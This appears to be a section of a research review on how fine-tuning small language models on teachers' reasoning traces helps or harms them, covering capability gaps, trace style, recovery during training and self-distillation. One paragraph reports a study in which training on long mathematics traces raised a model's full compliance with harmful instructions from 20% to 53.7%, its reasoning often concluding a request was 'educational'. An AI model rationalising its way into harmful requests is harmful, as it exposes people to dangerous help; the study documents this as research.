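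The capability-gap account could still explain the counting result. If the traces give a total without counting the objects one by one, every student might adopt that shortcut and succeed about half the time. The 7B student would lose the most because its old method was the best. This is the change of habit from the formula for accuracy, and it would fit with the 7B student ending up near the smaller ones. Kajitsuka and colleagues did not examine the students' wrong answers, so this remains a guess. If it is right, the loss comes from a step missing from the traces and has little to do with the teacher's strength.

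### The content of the traces

A teacher's strength is a poor guide to whether its traces need a skill the student lacks, because a strong teacher may write out every small step and a weak one may skip several. The largest study of teacher choice, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), also found that neither a teacher's size nor its own score reliably predicts how well its students do. The researchers paired 11 teachers with five base models, used 5,000 mathematics problems, and trained each pair three times on fresh traces.

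DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, was nearly the best teacher for a 14B Qwen student. For a 3B student, it ranked behind six other teachers, and the best was an 8B model. That pattern looks like a capacity gap, but gpt-oss-120b produced worse students than Magistral-Small at every student size, even though it scored 88.3% itself and Magistral-Small scored 71.0%. Yang, Lai and colleagues suggest that teachers from a model family distant from the student's reason in ways that are hard for students to learn.

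Even the ranking of the same two teachers can differ between studies. All five students in this study did better with DeepSeek-R1 than with gpt-oss-120b. Li, Xi and colleagues, whose work on reasoning patterns came up earlier, found the opposite for their four students, using about 500,000 problems instead of 5,000. Students may need a lot of data to get used to an unfamiliar way of reasoning, which could explain the conflicting results, but the two studies also differ in other ways.

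In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest of four teachers produced worse students than the weakest. They trained 8B and 32B students to solve problems by typing commands into a computer, using about 8,100 records of successful work from each teacher on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest teacher, scored 69.4% on the test, and its students scored 5.6% (8B) and 15.5% (32B). DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest, scored 39.3%, and its students scored 10.5% and 20.6%.

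Opus worked quickly, and only 2.5% of its actions followed an inspection of the file or folder concerned, compared with 13.4% for DeepSeek. When Yang, Tao and colleagues excluded such inspections from the training of DeepSeek's 32B student, its score fell from 20.6% to 17.2%. Excluding the same number of randomly chosen turns lowered it only to 19.1%. As in Gao's argument, a student that copies Opus learns to act without inspecting first, but may be much worse than Opus at guessing what an inspection would have shown.

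DeepSeek was the best teacher for both students, so the result does not come from a mismatch between a large teacher and a small student. Even the records from Opus greatly improved the 32B student, which had scored only about 3.5% before training, so the result is not a case of harm either.

Some researchers have begun to judge traces by how they look to the particular student. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) has each teacher reword a sample of questions and picks the one whose wording the student finds most probable. For complete traces, Yang, Lai and colleagues found that probability alone was a poor guide, since the most familiar traces had little to teach. They proposed a ratio instead:

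$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \text{rank}(t_k)}{\sum_k -\log p(t_k)}$$

Here t_k is a token of the trace and p is the probability the student assigns to it. The rank is the token's position among the student's candidates, where 1 is the most probable. A low ratio means that the student gave the tokens low probability but still ranked them near the top. Across the 11 teachers, the ranking by this ratio closely matched the ranking by the students' final scores, with an average correlation of 0.86.

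However, the ratio measures familiarity and can fail to show that the student lacks a skill. If the student cannot compute a digit of a product and spreads its probability evenly over all ten digits, the correct one has an average rank of 5.5 and a loss of 2.3, for a ratio of about 2.4. For a 7B Qwen student, the best teacher's traces had a ratio of 2.89. By this measure, digits the student can't work out would count as unusually suitable training material.

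## What small and large models learn from long reasoning traces

In long traces, a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 checks its results, expresses doubt about them and tries other approaches, using stock phrases as it does so. Researchers can count those phrases in a student model's answers and separately grade the answers for correctness to see whether the student has learned to check its work or has only picked up the wording.

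### Reflective phrases after 8,000 examples

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and could already follow instructions. The traces were DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions to mathematics problems, in six sets of 8,000 to about 220,000 examples. Each model's score is its average over three tests: AIME, AMC and 500 problems from MATH.

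To measure reflection, the researchers searched the answers to the MATH problems for phrases such as "double-check" and "think again", and had GPT-4o-mini judge the same answers as a cross-check. The share of the Qwen models' answers that were reflective rose from less than 5% before fine-tuning to about 75% after fine-tuning on 8,000 examples. In the 1.5B and 3B models, reflective answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others.

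Accuracy fell over the same 8,000 examples. Gemma-3-1B fell to about a quarter of its original score, and even Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 50% to 45%. With more data, every model recovered at least partly, and the larger ones recovered sooner. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its baseline after 16,000 examples and reached 66% after 32,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 to get slightly above its baseline. After all 220,000 examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B still scored 11%, down from 14% before fine-tuning, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down from 24%.

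Li and colleagues found that small students do better with short traces, but they used only 5,383 problems for that comparison. Luo and colleagues' smallest set had more, so Li and colleagues' result may describe students at the worst point of the curve.

Luo and colleagues raised the batch size from 8 to 128 as the amount of data grew, and used fewer epochs for the largest sets. By their published settings, every model received between about 3,000 and 4,000 updates, so the recovery did not come from more training updates. Over-updating, which Kajitsuka and colleagues suspected in their own experiments, also can't explain why 8,000 examples did more damage than 128,000. Batch size might explain some of the difference, because small batches make each update noisier and the learning rate was the same throughout.

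### Failing at arithmetic the student could already do

A model can fail a competition problem for many reasons, so Luo and colleagues also wrote a simpler test. It has 400 expressions, each with 5 to 15 basic arithmetic operations on numbers from 1 to 100, and every intermediate result is a whole number. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on this test dropped by 30%, while its average answer grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. The other models also got worse, except for the two smallest Llama models, which had scored below 20% before training.

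One of the problems was (14 × 21 × 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) − 11 + 59 + 71 + 60, which comes to 11,440. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B solved it in a few lines. After fine-tuning on 8,000 traces, it worked correctly as far as 11,250, split the next number, 59, into 50 and 9, and wrote that 11,250 + 50 is 11,290. This slip led to a total of 11,430. The model then tried a second route, adding 59, 71 and 60 first, but made another mistake and got 11,340. It went back over the first route, repeated the slip, wrote "Correct" after it, concluded that the second route must have used the wrong order of operations, and answered 11,430. The version trained on 64,000 traces also checked its work several times, but it answered 11,440.

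Before fine-tuning, the 3B model could already do all the arithmetic this problem needed, but it couldn't manage a long solution, which requires finding out which of two conflicting results is wrong, redoing a step instead of copying it, and stopping. Under the capability-gap account, this is a missing skill because the traces presuppose it. It differs from ACCount37's example, in which the student can't do the calculation itself. However, the model's arithmetic also got worse. The fine-tuned model got 11,250 + 50 wrong, while the original had added 59 to the same number in one step.

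Luo and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to error accumulation, since a longer answer has more chances to go wrong. The size of the effect is plausible. If a model gets 93% of answers right and then writes six times as many steps, with the same error rate per step and no repairs, its accuracy falls to 0.93⁶, or about 65%. But this assumes that any wrong step spoils the answer, as in the worst case behind the compounding-error bound. Many of the extra steps in the example are checks, which should catch errors. The test also shows only that answers got longer as accuracy fell. Counting the errors per calculation before and after training would help show whether the model made more mistakes because it wrote more steps or because each step became less reliable.

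### The same traces for four sizes of student

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the data fixed and tracked the students through training. The students were pretrained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. They trained on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with a correct long trace written by Qwen3-32B. Each student went through the set eight times, in 640 updates of 256 examples. The table shows the percentage of problems solved and the length of the answers. Each cell gives the value before training, the lowest score or greatest length during training, and the final value.

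| Student | MATH, 500 problems | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Tokens per MATH answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 58.9 → 42.9 → 56.2 | 9.1 → 4.1 → 7.0 | 1,700 → 24,800 → 16,800 |
| 4B | 70.8 → 62.9 → 86.2 | 20.6 → 14.5 → 24.4 | 1,200 → 28,200 → 7,600 |
| 8B | 76.8 → 44.4 → 90.1 | 29.1 → 22.7 → 31.0 | 900 → 24,300 → 6,600 |
| 14B | 77.8 → 68.2 → 95.1 | 37.5 → 14.8 → 55.1 | 1,100 → 22,900 → 5,300 |

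The three larger students reached their lowest MATH scores after 20 updates, only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the examples. By then, the 14B student's correct answers must have averaged more than 18,000 tokens, even if every wrong answer ran to the limit of 32,768. Before training, its answers, right and wrong, averaged about 1,100 tokens. The model either wrote at length before answering or kept writing after it had answered.

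Ren and colleagues repeated the 14B run with three random seeds and saw the same dip each time. They also found it with traces from DeepSeek-R1, and with a Granite model whose MATH score fell from 74.5% to 20.1% before rising to 92.9%. None of these models had been instruction-tuned, so the dip can't simply be the loss of a developer's earlier fine-tuning.

On an instruction-following test, the 14B model scored 64.2 before training, 58.2 after one pass through the data and 65.9 after four. A researcher who stopped after one pass, as Ren and colleagues say an earlier study of mathematics training did, would conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the model.

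The 1.7B student also recovered on MATH, but only to about its baseline, and it remained below baseline on programming. Its answers stayed long. In one number-theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it ran out of tokens. Ren and colleagues describe its gains as marginal or negative on every benchmark, but their figures show a rise from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions.

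A control experiment helps to explain the small student's trouble. Qwen3-32B's traces consist of a long exploration followed by a tidy written solution. Ren and colleagues deleted the exploration and trained each student on the solutions alone. Compared with training on the full traces, the 1.7B student did slightly better on MATH (59.5% instead of 56.2%) and gained about as much on MMLU-Pro, so the MMLU-Pro gain did not depend on long reasoning. The 14B student did much worse with the solutions alone, solving 17.0% of AIME problems instead of 66.0%. Li and colleagues found a similar crossover between small and large students, but in this experiment one teacher wrote both kinds of trace for the same problems.

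The largest difference for the 1.7B student was on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where it scored 9.4% after training on full traces and 27.1% after training on the short ones. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options. The 9.4% score means the student often gave no usable answer, and its answers averaged 28,200 tokens, close to the limit. The short traces raised its score on this test mostly by teaching it to finish its answers.

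### Signs that the larger student learned more than the phrases

In the 14B student's correct programming solutions, backtracking phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" rose from zero to 18.6 per 1,000 tokens after 40 updates, but its accuracy had not improved. By the end of training, these phrases had fallen to 8.2 per 1,000 tokens and accuracy had risen to 55.1%. Checking phrases were more common in correct solutions than in incorrect ones (6.7 versus 4.0 per 1,000 tokens). These counts are based on fixed word lists, so they don't distinguish real checks from empty ones, but a student that only imitated the wording would probably not use less of it as training went on.

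Ren and colleagues also compared how well the 14B and 1.7B students predicted 11 of the longest training traces, about 122,000 tokens in all. The 14B student gave the correct token a higher probability 89% of the time. The words where its lead was large included "therefore", "alternatively", "maybe" and "wait". Ren and colleagues infer that the small student learns to calculate but not when to reconsider.

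This fits the arithmetic transcripts, but the larger model's lead could also come from memorisation. Both students had trained on these traces eight times, and a larger model memorises more. Memorisation helps most with words that are hard to predict from context, and Li, Xi and colleagues found in their work on reasoning patterns that words such as "wait" and "perhaps" are among the hardest. Traces that neither student had seen would have made a better test.

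### What the training examples contributed

Models seem to need repetition to learn from long traces. Ren and colleagues compared two ways of training the 14B student for 640 updates of 32 examples each. After eight passes through about 2,500 examples, it scored 61.7% on AIME and 51.7% on programming, compared with 48.0% and 45.4% after one pass through all 20,480. Eight passes through the full set with larger batches did better than either, so variety helped too.

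The result with 2,500 examples also complicates Luo and colleagues' finding. Their 14B student scored below its baseline after four passes through 8,000 examples, while Ren and colleagues' student improved a great deal with only 2,500. The two experiments differ in the starting model, the teacher, the batch size and the number of updates (about 4,000 compared with 640). A small number of examples evidently does not cause the harm by itself.

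In another experiment, the 14B student trained on Qwen3-32B's long solutions to 20,000 Countdown puzzles, which contained almost no mathematics beyond simple arithmetic. It improved from 77.8% to 91.5% on MATH, from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME and from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming. The blogger who fine-tuned a 3B model on Countdown had used solutions that go straight to the right combination, while these traces show the search, including failed attempts and changes of plan. The student could use that way of working on other problems.

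The benefit depended on the student's other abilities. The 8B and 4B students also improved on MATH, but the 1.7B student's score fell slightly, to 57.1%. Training on the Countdown traces raised the MATH score of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, only from 53.7% to 54.5%, while long mathematics traces raised it to 80.3%. Ren and colleagues suggest that this model lacked the mathematical knowledge that the search would draw on. On this view, managing a long solution is a separate skill that raises scores only when the model can already do the individual steps.

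The habit of exploring also spread to harmful requests, where developers do not want it. The 14B model complied fully with 20.0% of 300 harmful instructions before training, 53.7% after training on the long mathematics traces, and 23.3% after training on those traces with the explorations deleted. After training on the full traces, the model's reasoning often led it to answer, for example by concluding that the request was for educational purposes.

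Ren and colleagues' last training set contained human solutions to the same mathematics problems. These were short and uneven in quality, and some skipped steps. Training on them lowered the 14B student's score from 77.8% to 74.8% on MATH and from 37.5% to 20.4% on programming. The 8B student fell from 76.8% to 72.5% on MATH and from 29.1% to 7.9% on programming. Qwen3-32B's tidy solutions, which also contain no exploration, raised the MATH scores of both students, to 82.4% for the 14B and 77.4% for the 8B.

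The fall on MATH is what the capability-gap account would predict for traces with missing steps. The 8B student's average answer shrank from 907 tokens to 564, which suggests that it wrote out less of its working. However, the programming scores fell much further, and training on mathematics solutions with missing steps does not teach a model to leave steps out of a program. The poor quality or unfamiliar style of the human solutions may have harmed the model more generally.

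### Ten examples and a change of format

A higher score after fine-tuning can also mislead, because the student may only have learned to present what it could already work out. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained mathematics model. They fine-tuned it on ten worked solutions, twenty times over, and then spoiled the solutions in various ways. The table gives the average score on five mathematics tests.

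| Content of the ten examples | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 37.8 |
| Worked solutions with correct answers | 64.0 |
| Worked solutions with incorrect answers | 62.6 |
| Worked solutions with the steps out of order | 52.4 |
| Worked solutions with garbled text | 51.6 |
| Worked solutions to other problems | 46.7 |
| Correct answers without any working | 8.3 |

Ten examples can't teach a model much mathematics, especially if they are wrong, so the model must have had most of the ability already. The examples got it to lay out its work in steps. Adding more examples, up to 2,500 from each source of problems, brought no further improvement. In terms of the formula for accuracy, these student models improved because they moved towards a method they had already mastered.

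The last row shows the opposite and is some of the clearest evidence for the capability-gap account. Examples that give only the answer train the model to solve the whole problem in one step. After ten such examples, the average fell from 37.8% to 8.3%, and the score on GSM8K's word problems fell from 59.4% to 2.6%. The amount of training can't be the reason, because equally long training on garbled solutions raised the scores. The most likely explanation is that the model learned to answer immediately and stopped working in steps, which it needs to do to solve these problems. Yang, Huang and colleagues do not report how often it answered without working, so this change is inferred from the scores.

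Yang, Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with correct worked solutions on other models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B nearly doubled its average on six tests, from 24.1% to 46.9%, while DeepSeek-Math-7B stayed at about 10%. They conclude that weaker models can't learn the format from so few examples. But on four of the six tests, DeepSeek-Math-7B's score was the same to the first decimal place before and after training. The training may have barely changed the model, in which case the result is weak evidence about what it can learn. Its instruction-tuned version averaged 37.8%, so some kind of further training could improve it.

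### A stage on the way or a lasting state

Luo and colleagues propose that students first copy the surface of long reasoning and later learn its structure. Ren and colleagues' larger students fit this description well. Their answers became very long and their scores fell, then the answers shortened and the scores rose past the baseline. Long traces also taught Ren and colleagues' 14B student something it did not find through RL on the same questions in the same number of updates. It reached 66.0% on AIME after SFT and 19.7% after RL, though the two methods did not use equal amounts of computation. For students like these, the first two parts of ACCount37's claim are true only temporarily.

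The smallest students may be different. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B were still below their baselines after more than 200,000 traces, and Ren and colleagues read the 1.7B student's endless checking as a sign of limited capability. But their data do not establish a limit, because the learning rate fell almost to zero towards the end of training, which would have levelled off any student's progress. They also trained only the 14B student for more than eight passes. Size does not reliably predict which students will stay below their baselines either, since Luo and colleagues' 1.5B student got past its own.

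Luo and colleagues' RL results also count against a permanent limit. RL alone improved the original 0.5B model only slightly. The version that had first trained on 128,000 long traces began lower, but it quickly caught up, its answers got shorter, and it finished about 13% above the baseline and more than 60% above its own score before RL. Evidently, it had learned something useful from the traces that SFT had not turned into correct answers. But students that had trained on only 8,000 traces stayed below the models that had started RL without any long traces.

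*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* shows how easily reflective phrases can be separated from the ability to complete a solution. The students had 0.5 to about 1 billion parameters, and LoRA stored what each had learned in 16 directions per layer. Students of teachers that reason at length shared about 5 to 8 of these directions. Removing them cut reflective phrases to between 0.2% and 10% of their former level, and the students wrote short, complete solutions. Adding the same directions at double strength to students of short-answer teachers produced the phrases, but the students rarely finished a solution.

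Reflection can't explain all of the harm to these students. They scored below their untrained versions in 41 of 54 combinations of student and teacher. The student lost accuracy in six of the nine combinations in which the teacher gave only short answers. Removing the shared directions did not raise average accuracy above the untrained level either.

Training a 1.7B model well beyond 640 updates, with the learning rate falling later, would help test whether the smallest students are stuck. One could measure how many answers the model finishes and how often its checks correct an error. If both kept rising, the copied phrases would be a slow stage of learning. If both levelled off while the student continued to fit its training traces better, that would be strong evidence of a limit.

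## Explanations of fine-tuning harm that need no missing skill

A student can get worse at mathematics even when its training examples contain no difficult steps. In 2026, AI control researchers trained students from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on off-model data, which is text generated by a different model. AI control aims to keep models safe to use even if they have harmful goals. The training data consisted of answers to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary chat requests, written by teachers ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. After training with LoRA, each student answered 200 problems from each of four tests: MMLU (general knowledge, with one-token multiple-choice answers), IFEval (following instructions), MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems.

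The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval. Some did much worse on MATH-500 and the olympiad problems, though how much worse depended on the pairing of student and teacher. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder levels, so the damage seems to grow with the amount of reasoning a problem needs. Alpaca contains a few simple mathematics problems, but removing them made no difference.

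These results mean that fine-tuning can harm a model without a capability gap. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters is very unlikely to lack a skill that Llama-3.1-8B uses to answer a chat request, yet it also lost accuracy after training on Llama's answers. The researchers tested four explanations.

### Weak teachers, improbable text and noise

The student might infer from a weak teacher's chat answers how capable the teacher is, and then solve mathematics problems at that level. But Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. A line fitted to students' accuracy losses and the differences between their scores and their teachers' also predicts considerable harm when the scores are equal. The predicted harm seems to reach zero only where the teacher scores about 13 percentage points higher.

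That fitted line depends heavily on the two Llama models, which are poor at mathematics and whose answers tended to harm the other students. Without them the correlation is 0.389, so the difference in scores accounts for only about 15% of the variation in harm. The Qwen results with stronger teachers are better evidence because they don't depend on the line. A teacher's weakness may still contribute to the harm. If so, the trend would fit poorly with the capability-gap account, since a weaker teacher is less likely to assume advanced skills.

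The harm could also arise because text the student finds improbable pushes its weights in erratic directions. But the student's perplexity on the teacher's answers correlated only weakly with the harm. The researchers also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers that the teacher had written. These lists had a higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less damage. Improbable text is therefore not enough to cause the harm, although number lists are an unusual case. Their digits are partly random, so their effects on the weights may largely cancel out during training, as they do for a product the student can't compute. Improbable words in ordinary prose could have a more consistent effect.

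The third explanation is that fine-tuning amounts to adding noise to the weights, which should make the student worse at everything. To test this, the researchers trained students on an even mixture of their own answers, labelled mode A, and the teacher's, labelled mode B. The student did worse at mathematics with mode B in the prompt, but the same weights worked as well as before with mode A. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the Qwen students showed the same pattern, but Llama-3.3-70B got worse in both modes, so general damage remains possible in that case.

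### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

The researchers favour the fourth explanation, that the student adopts the teacher's way of reasoning but is bad at using it. Qwen models, for example, normally lay out mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, often even when answering chat requests, but they stopped after training on Llama-3.1-8B's answers. When developers use RL to train a model to solve problems, the model learns from solutions it writes itself, so it has mostly practised reasoning in its own style.

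The best evidence is how easily the students recovered. Students fine-tuned on Llama-3.1-8B's answers usually regained their original accuracy quickly after training on a few chat answers they had generated before that fine-tuning. The chat answers were unrelated to the mathematics tests, so the students can't have relearned mathematics from them.

In another test, the researchers gave the fine-tuned student some text from the original student's solution and had it continue from there. Such an opening could help simply because it contains part of the working, so they gave the same openings to Llama models. The Qwen students improved much faster than the Llama models, as one would expect if the openings brought back a familiar method.

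In two further results, the harm depended on which text the training affected. Training on the number lists, which give a student no reasoning style to copy, did little harm. The researchers also trained Qwen3 models that can answer either directly or after a separate stretch of reasoning. They used off-model answers without reasoning for training, then switched reasoning on for the tests. The damage was smaller, presumably because training had not changed the style of the reasoning.

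The last test used inoculation prompting, in which a prompt asks for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. The researchers put ten Alpaca questions with the teacher's answers in the prompt during training and removed them for the tests. This partly protected Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 but helped Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B less. Ten examples answered by a Qwen model instead of the teacher never helped.

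The researchers call each of these results weak on its own but find them compelling together. Another of their experiments narrows what "style" can mean. They had models answer Alpaca requests in the voice of a pirate, then trained each model on its own answers so that it would talk that way without being asked. This large change of voice did almost no harm except on IFEval, which marks answers down for some features of pirate speech. Because each model had written its own training answers, it had probably kept its usual way of dividing up a problem and checking the result. If the explanation is right, the harm comes from losing those habits and has little to do with vocabulary.

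In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues studied training in which a teacher scores text the student has written. They name compatible thinking patterns between teacher and student as one of two conditions for success.

### What a quick recovery leaves open

Quick recovery is weaker evidence against a capability gap than it appears. In the earlier example of the accuracy formula, fine-tuning raised a, the share of problems on which the student uses the new approach, and accuracy fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. If a little training on the student's own answers then returns a to its old value, accuracy returns to 54.5%, even though s, the success rate of the new approach, has not improved. Using the new approach less often restores accuracy whether that approach failed because of its style or because it includes a step the student can't do.

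Recovery shows that b, the success rate of the old approach, survived, which counts against fine-tuning having erased the student's mathematical ability. Results from giving the student openings from the original student's solutions are ambiguous in the same way, because these openings also return it to its old approach. In these experiments, the evidence against a missing skill is that the chat data was undemanding.

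The researchers also gave the original and fine-tuned versions of a Qwen3-30B model up to 64 tries at each olympiad problem. The gap between the two narrowed with more tries but did not close. So the fine-tuned model could still find many of the solutions, but it had become less likely to do so on any one try. RL restored accuracy only some of the time.

Counting fluency in another model's style as a skill would stretch the capability-gap account to cover almost any harm from text that the student would not have written itself. Unfamiliar style and missing skill also call for different remedies. Rewording a solution in the student's own style should help if the style is the problem, but it won't help the student do a ten-digit multiplication whose steps the solution leaves out.

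### The same problems in different styles

A personal blog post, *When Better Reasoning Traces Hurt*, describes a more direct test of style. The blogger had Qwen2.5-72B solve GSM8K problems under four instructions about how to write, kept the correct solutions that followed the instructions, and fine-tuned small base models on about 1,700 of them. Plain solutions went step by step. Scaffolded solutions restated the problem, numbered the steps and checked at the end that they had answered the question. Careful prose solutions spelled out the points where small models tend to make mistakes, without headings or labels. Schema solutions contained only labelled lines for facts and calculations. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

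| Student | Before | Plain | Scaffolded | Careful prose | Schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.3 | 49.7 | 47.3 | 45.7 | 33.3 |
| 3B | 74.0 | 85.3 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 70.0 |
| 7B | no usable result | 88.3 | 90.3 | 87.7 | 81.3 |

In the blogger's example, about a girl reading a 120-page book, all the solutions shown in full contain the same four calculations: 2 × 12, 12 + 24, 120 − 36 and 84 ÷ 2. If that is typical, a missing arithmetic skill can't explain why the 3B student scored 15 points lower with the schema than with plain solutions. The schema also caused the 3B student to make errors it had rarely made before, including repeating itself endlessly and combining quantities incorrectly.

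The drop from the 74.0% baseline to 70.0% is less certain. Judging by the scores, the test probably had 300 problems, so the difference is about 12 problems, and each result comes from a single run. The schema's solutions also contained fewer tokens than the plain ones, but the careful prose had the fewest and still did better than the schema, so the amount of text is unlikely to be the main reason the schema did worse.

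The harm was not visible in the training loss. The schema had one of the lowest losses of the four styles because its labels are easy to predict. A line labelled F2 follows one labelled F1, and a student can learn this without getting any better at mathematics.

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of style and correctness by training base models on human-written solutions, correct solutions from Gemma-2-27B, or Gemma-2-27B solutions with wrong answers. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on the human solutions, 38% after the correct Gemma solutions and 40% after the wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39%, 58% and 59%. Chandra and colleagues think the Gemma solutions helped more because they are closer to what the trained models would write themselves, and because a solution with a wrong answer often contains mostly sound steps. They found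 only minor faults in six of the ten wrong-answer solutions they read, and serious faults in four of ten with correct answers.

They then mixed correct solutions with others that Gemma had written to be thoroughly wrong, with invented formulas and false lemmas. The table shows Gemma-2-2B's score on 500 MATH problems and its loss at the start of training, which is low when the solutions resemble the model's own writing.

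| Training solutions | Best accuracy (%) | Loss at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 17 | 0.86 |
| Gemma, correct answer | 23 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, wrong answer | 19 | 0.58 |
| Gemma, a quarter thoroughly wrong | 18 | 0.55 |
| Gemma, half thoroughly wrong | 14 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, three quarters thoroughly wrong | 12 | 0.58 |
| Gemma, all thoroughly wrong | 8 | 0.59 |

The six sets of Gemma solutions look about equally familiar to the student, but accuracy ranges from 8% to 23%, so content matters a great deal once the style is fixed. Similarly, on Countdown puzzles, students trained on correct Gemma solutions scored 34% to 38%, compared with 16% to 21% for those trained on wrong ones. Familiarity can outweigh correctness when the errors are small, but it doesn't make up for incorrect reasoning.

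The advantage of model-written solutions over human ones also has two possible explanations. People writing solutions for other people leave out steps they consider obvious, while models usually write more of them down. Human solutions might therefore be worse training material by assuming skills the student lacks, which is the capability-gap account. To separate the two explanations, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. Accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. For Gemma-2-9B, the paraphrases did better than any other data.

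That favours the style explanation, provided the paraphrases added no steps. But the measured change in familiarity was tiny. Perplexity fell from 3.996 to 3.873, or about 0.03 nats per token, while the human and Gemma solutions had started 0.29 nats apart. Either perplexity doesn't measure the aspect of style that matters, or the paraphrasing also made the steps easier to follow.

### Examples that show less reasoning than the model normally does

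Training answers that are too brief can also do harm. Many datasets contain only a final answer or a short explanation, and a reasoning model trained on them may stop reasoning at length. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions whose answers contained no written reasoning. Its accuracy on such questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273.

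In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured how often a model still reasons separately from how well it does when it reasons. They fine-tuned four reasoning models on chemistry questions with short explanations. They counted a response as validly reasoned if it contained a complete, non-empty reasoning trace, whatever its quality. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B reasoned on only 60% of GSM8K problems under its default format. It solved 80% of all problems and 98% of those on which it reasoned.

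These figures give all but one of the values in the formula for accuracy. The new habit is to answer without reasoning, so a is 0.40 and b is 0.98. For the total to be 80%, s, the model's accuracy on problems where it skipped the reasoning, must be about 0.53. This estimate assumes that the two groups of problems were equally hard, which Twist and colleagues did not establish. They used 256 problems and two random seeds.

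Whether this counts as a capability gap depends on the task. Answering without intermediate steps is harder, and Qwen3-8B evidently needs its reasoning on many word problems. But its training examples contained no word problems, and its chemistry score rose during training even though it had stopped producing valid reasoning on chemistry altogether. The model learned a habit that worked for the new task and carried it over to mathematics, where it hurt performance. The capability-gap account fits the medical experiment better, because the loss there occurred on the trained task itself and the short answers left out steps that the model needed.

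A small change to the training often prevented the collapse. By default, Qwen3-8B's training data marks missing reasoning with an empty reasoning block, and the ordinary loss trains the model to reproduce that block. When Twist and colleagues excluded the block from the loss, Qwen3-8B kept reasoning on nearly all GSM8K problems and still learned from the answers. This may be why the Qwen3 models in the AI-control experiments also kept performing well when training left out their reasoning.

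The remedy did not work for every model. Even after Twist and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B on full reasoning traces from GPT-5-mini, it often began to reason but failed to finish, and it produced valid reasoning on only 22% of GSM8K problems. The reason could be unfamiliar style or the traces themselves. The same traces worked well for Qwen3-8B.

### Learning from a copy of the model that has seen the answer

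Shenfeld and colleagues' alternative to ordinary SFT, self-distillation fine-tuning, uses the same demonstrations without making the model copy them. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the question together with the demonstration. Another copy, the student, sees only the question and writes its own answer. At each token of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The objective is

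$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

Here x is the question, c the demonstration, π_θ the student and π the teacher. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are the same. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the two distributions swapped, and they updated the teacher gradually to follow the student.

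This method raised Olmo's accuracy to 43.7% using the same medical answers that had lowered it to 23.5% under ordinary SFT, and responses still averaged 4,180 tokens. The demonstrations evidently contained useful information. Ordinary SFT did harm by also making the model copy their form.

On a tool-use task, Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far a model's answers move when it sees a demonstration and when it is fine-tuned on demonstrations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems unaided and 100% when it saw a demonstration, which contains the right command. Its answers with the demonstration were 0.68 nats from its usual ones, compared with 1.26 nats after SFT on the demonstrations. Closeness to the student's style accounted for only part of the benefit. Training the student on a fixed set of answers written by the teacher worked better than ordinary SFT, but worse than having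 the student practise on its own attempts.

The method depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than SFT for a 3B model, but four points better for a 7B model and seven points better for a 14B model. It also had difficulty turning a model that does not reason at length into one that does. The teacher is made from the student, so it can't easily demonstrate a behaviour the student doesn't have.

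*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that self-distillation can also do harm, lowering performance in mathematics by up to 40% in some models. The more information the teacher had about the solution, the less uncertainty it expressed. The student learned to write shorter, more confident reasoning. It improved quickly on the kinds of problem it trained on but did worse on unfamiliar ones, where doubting a first attempt is useful.

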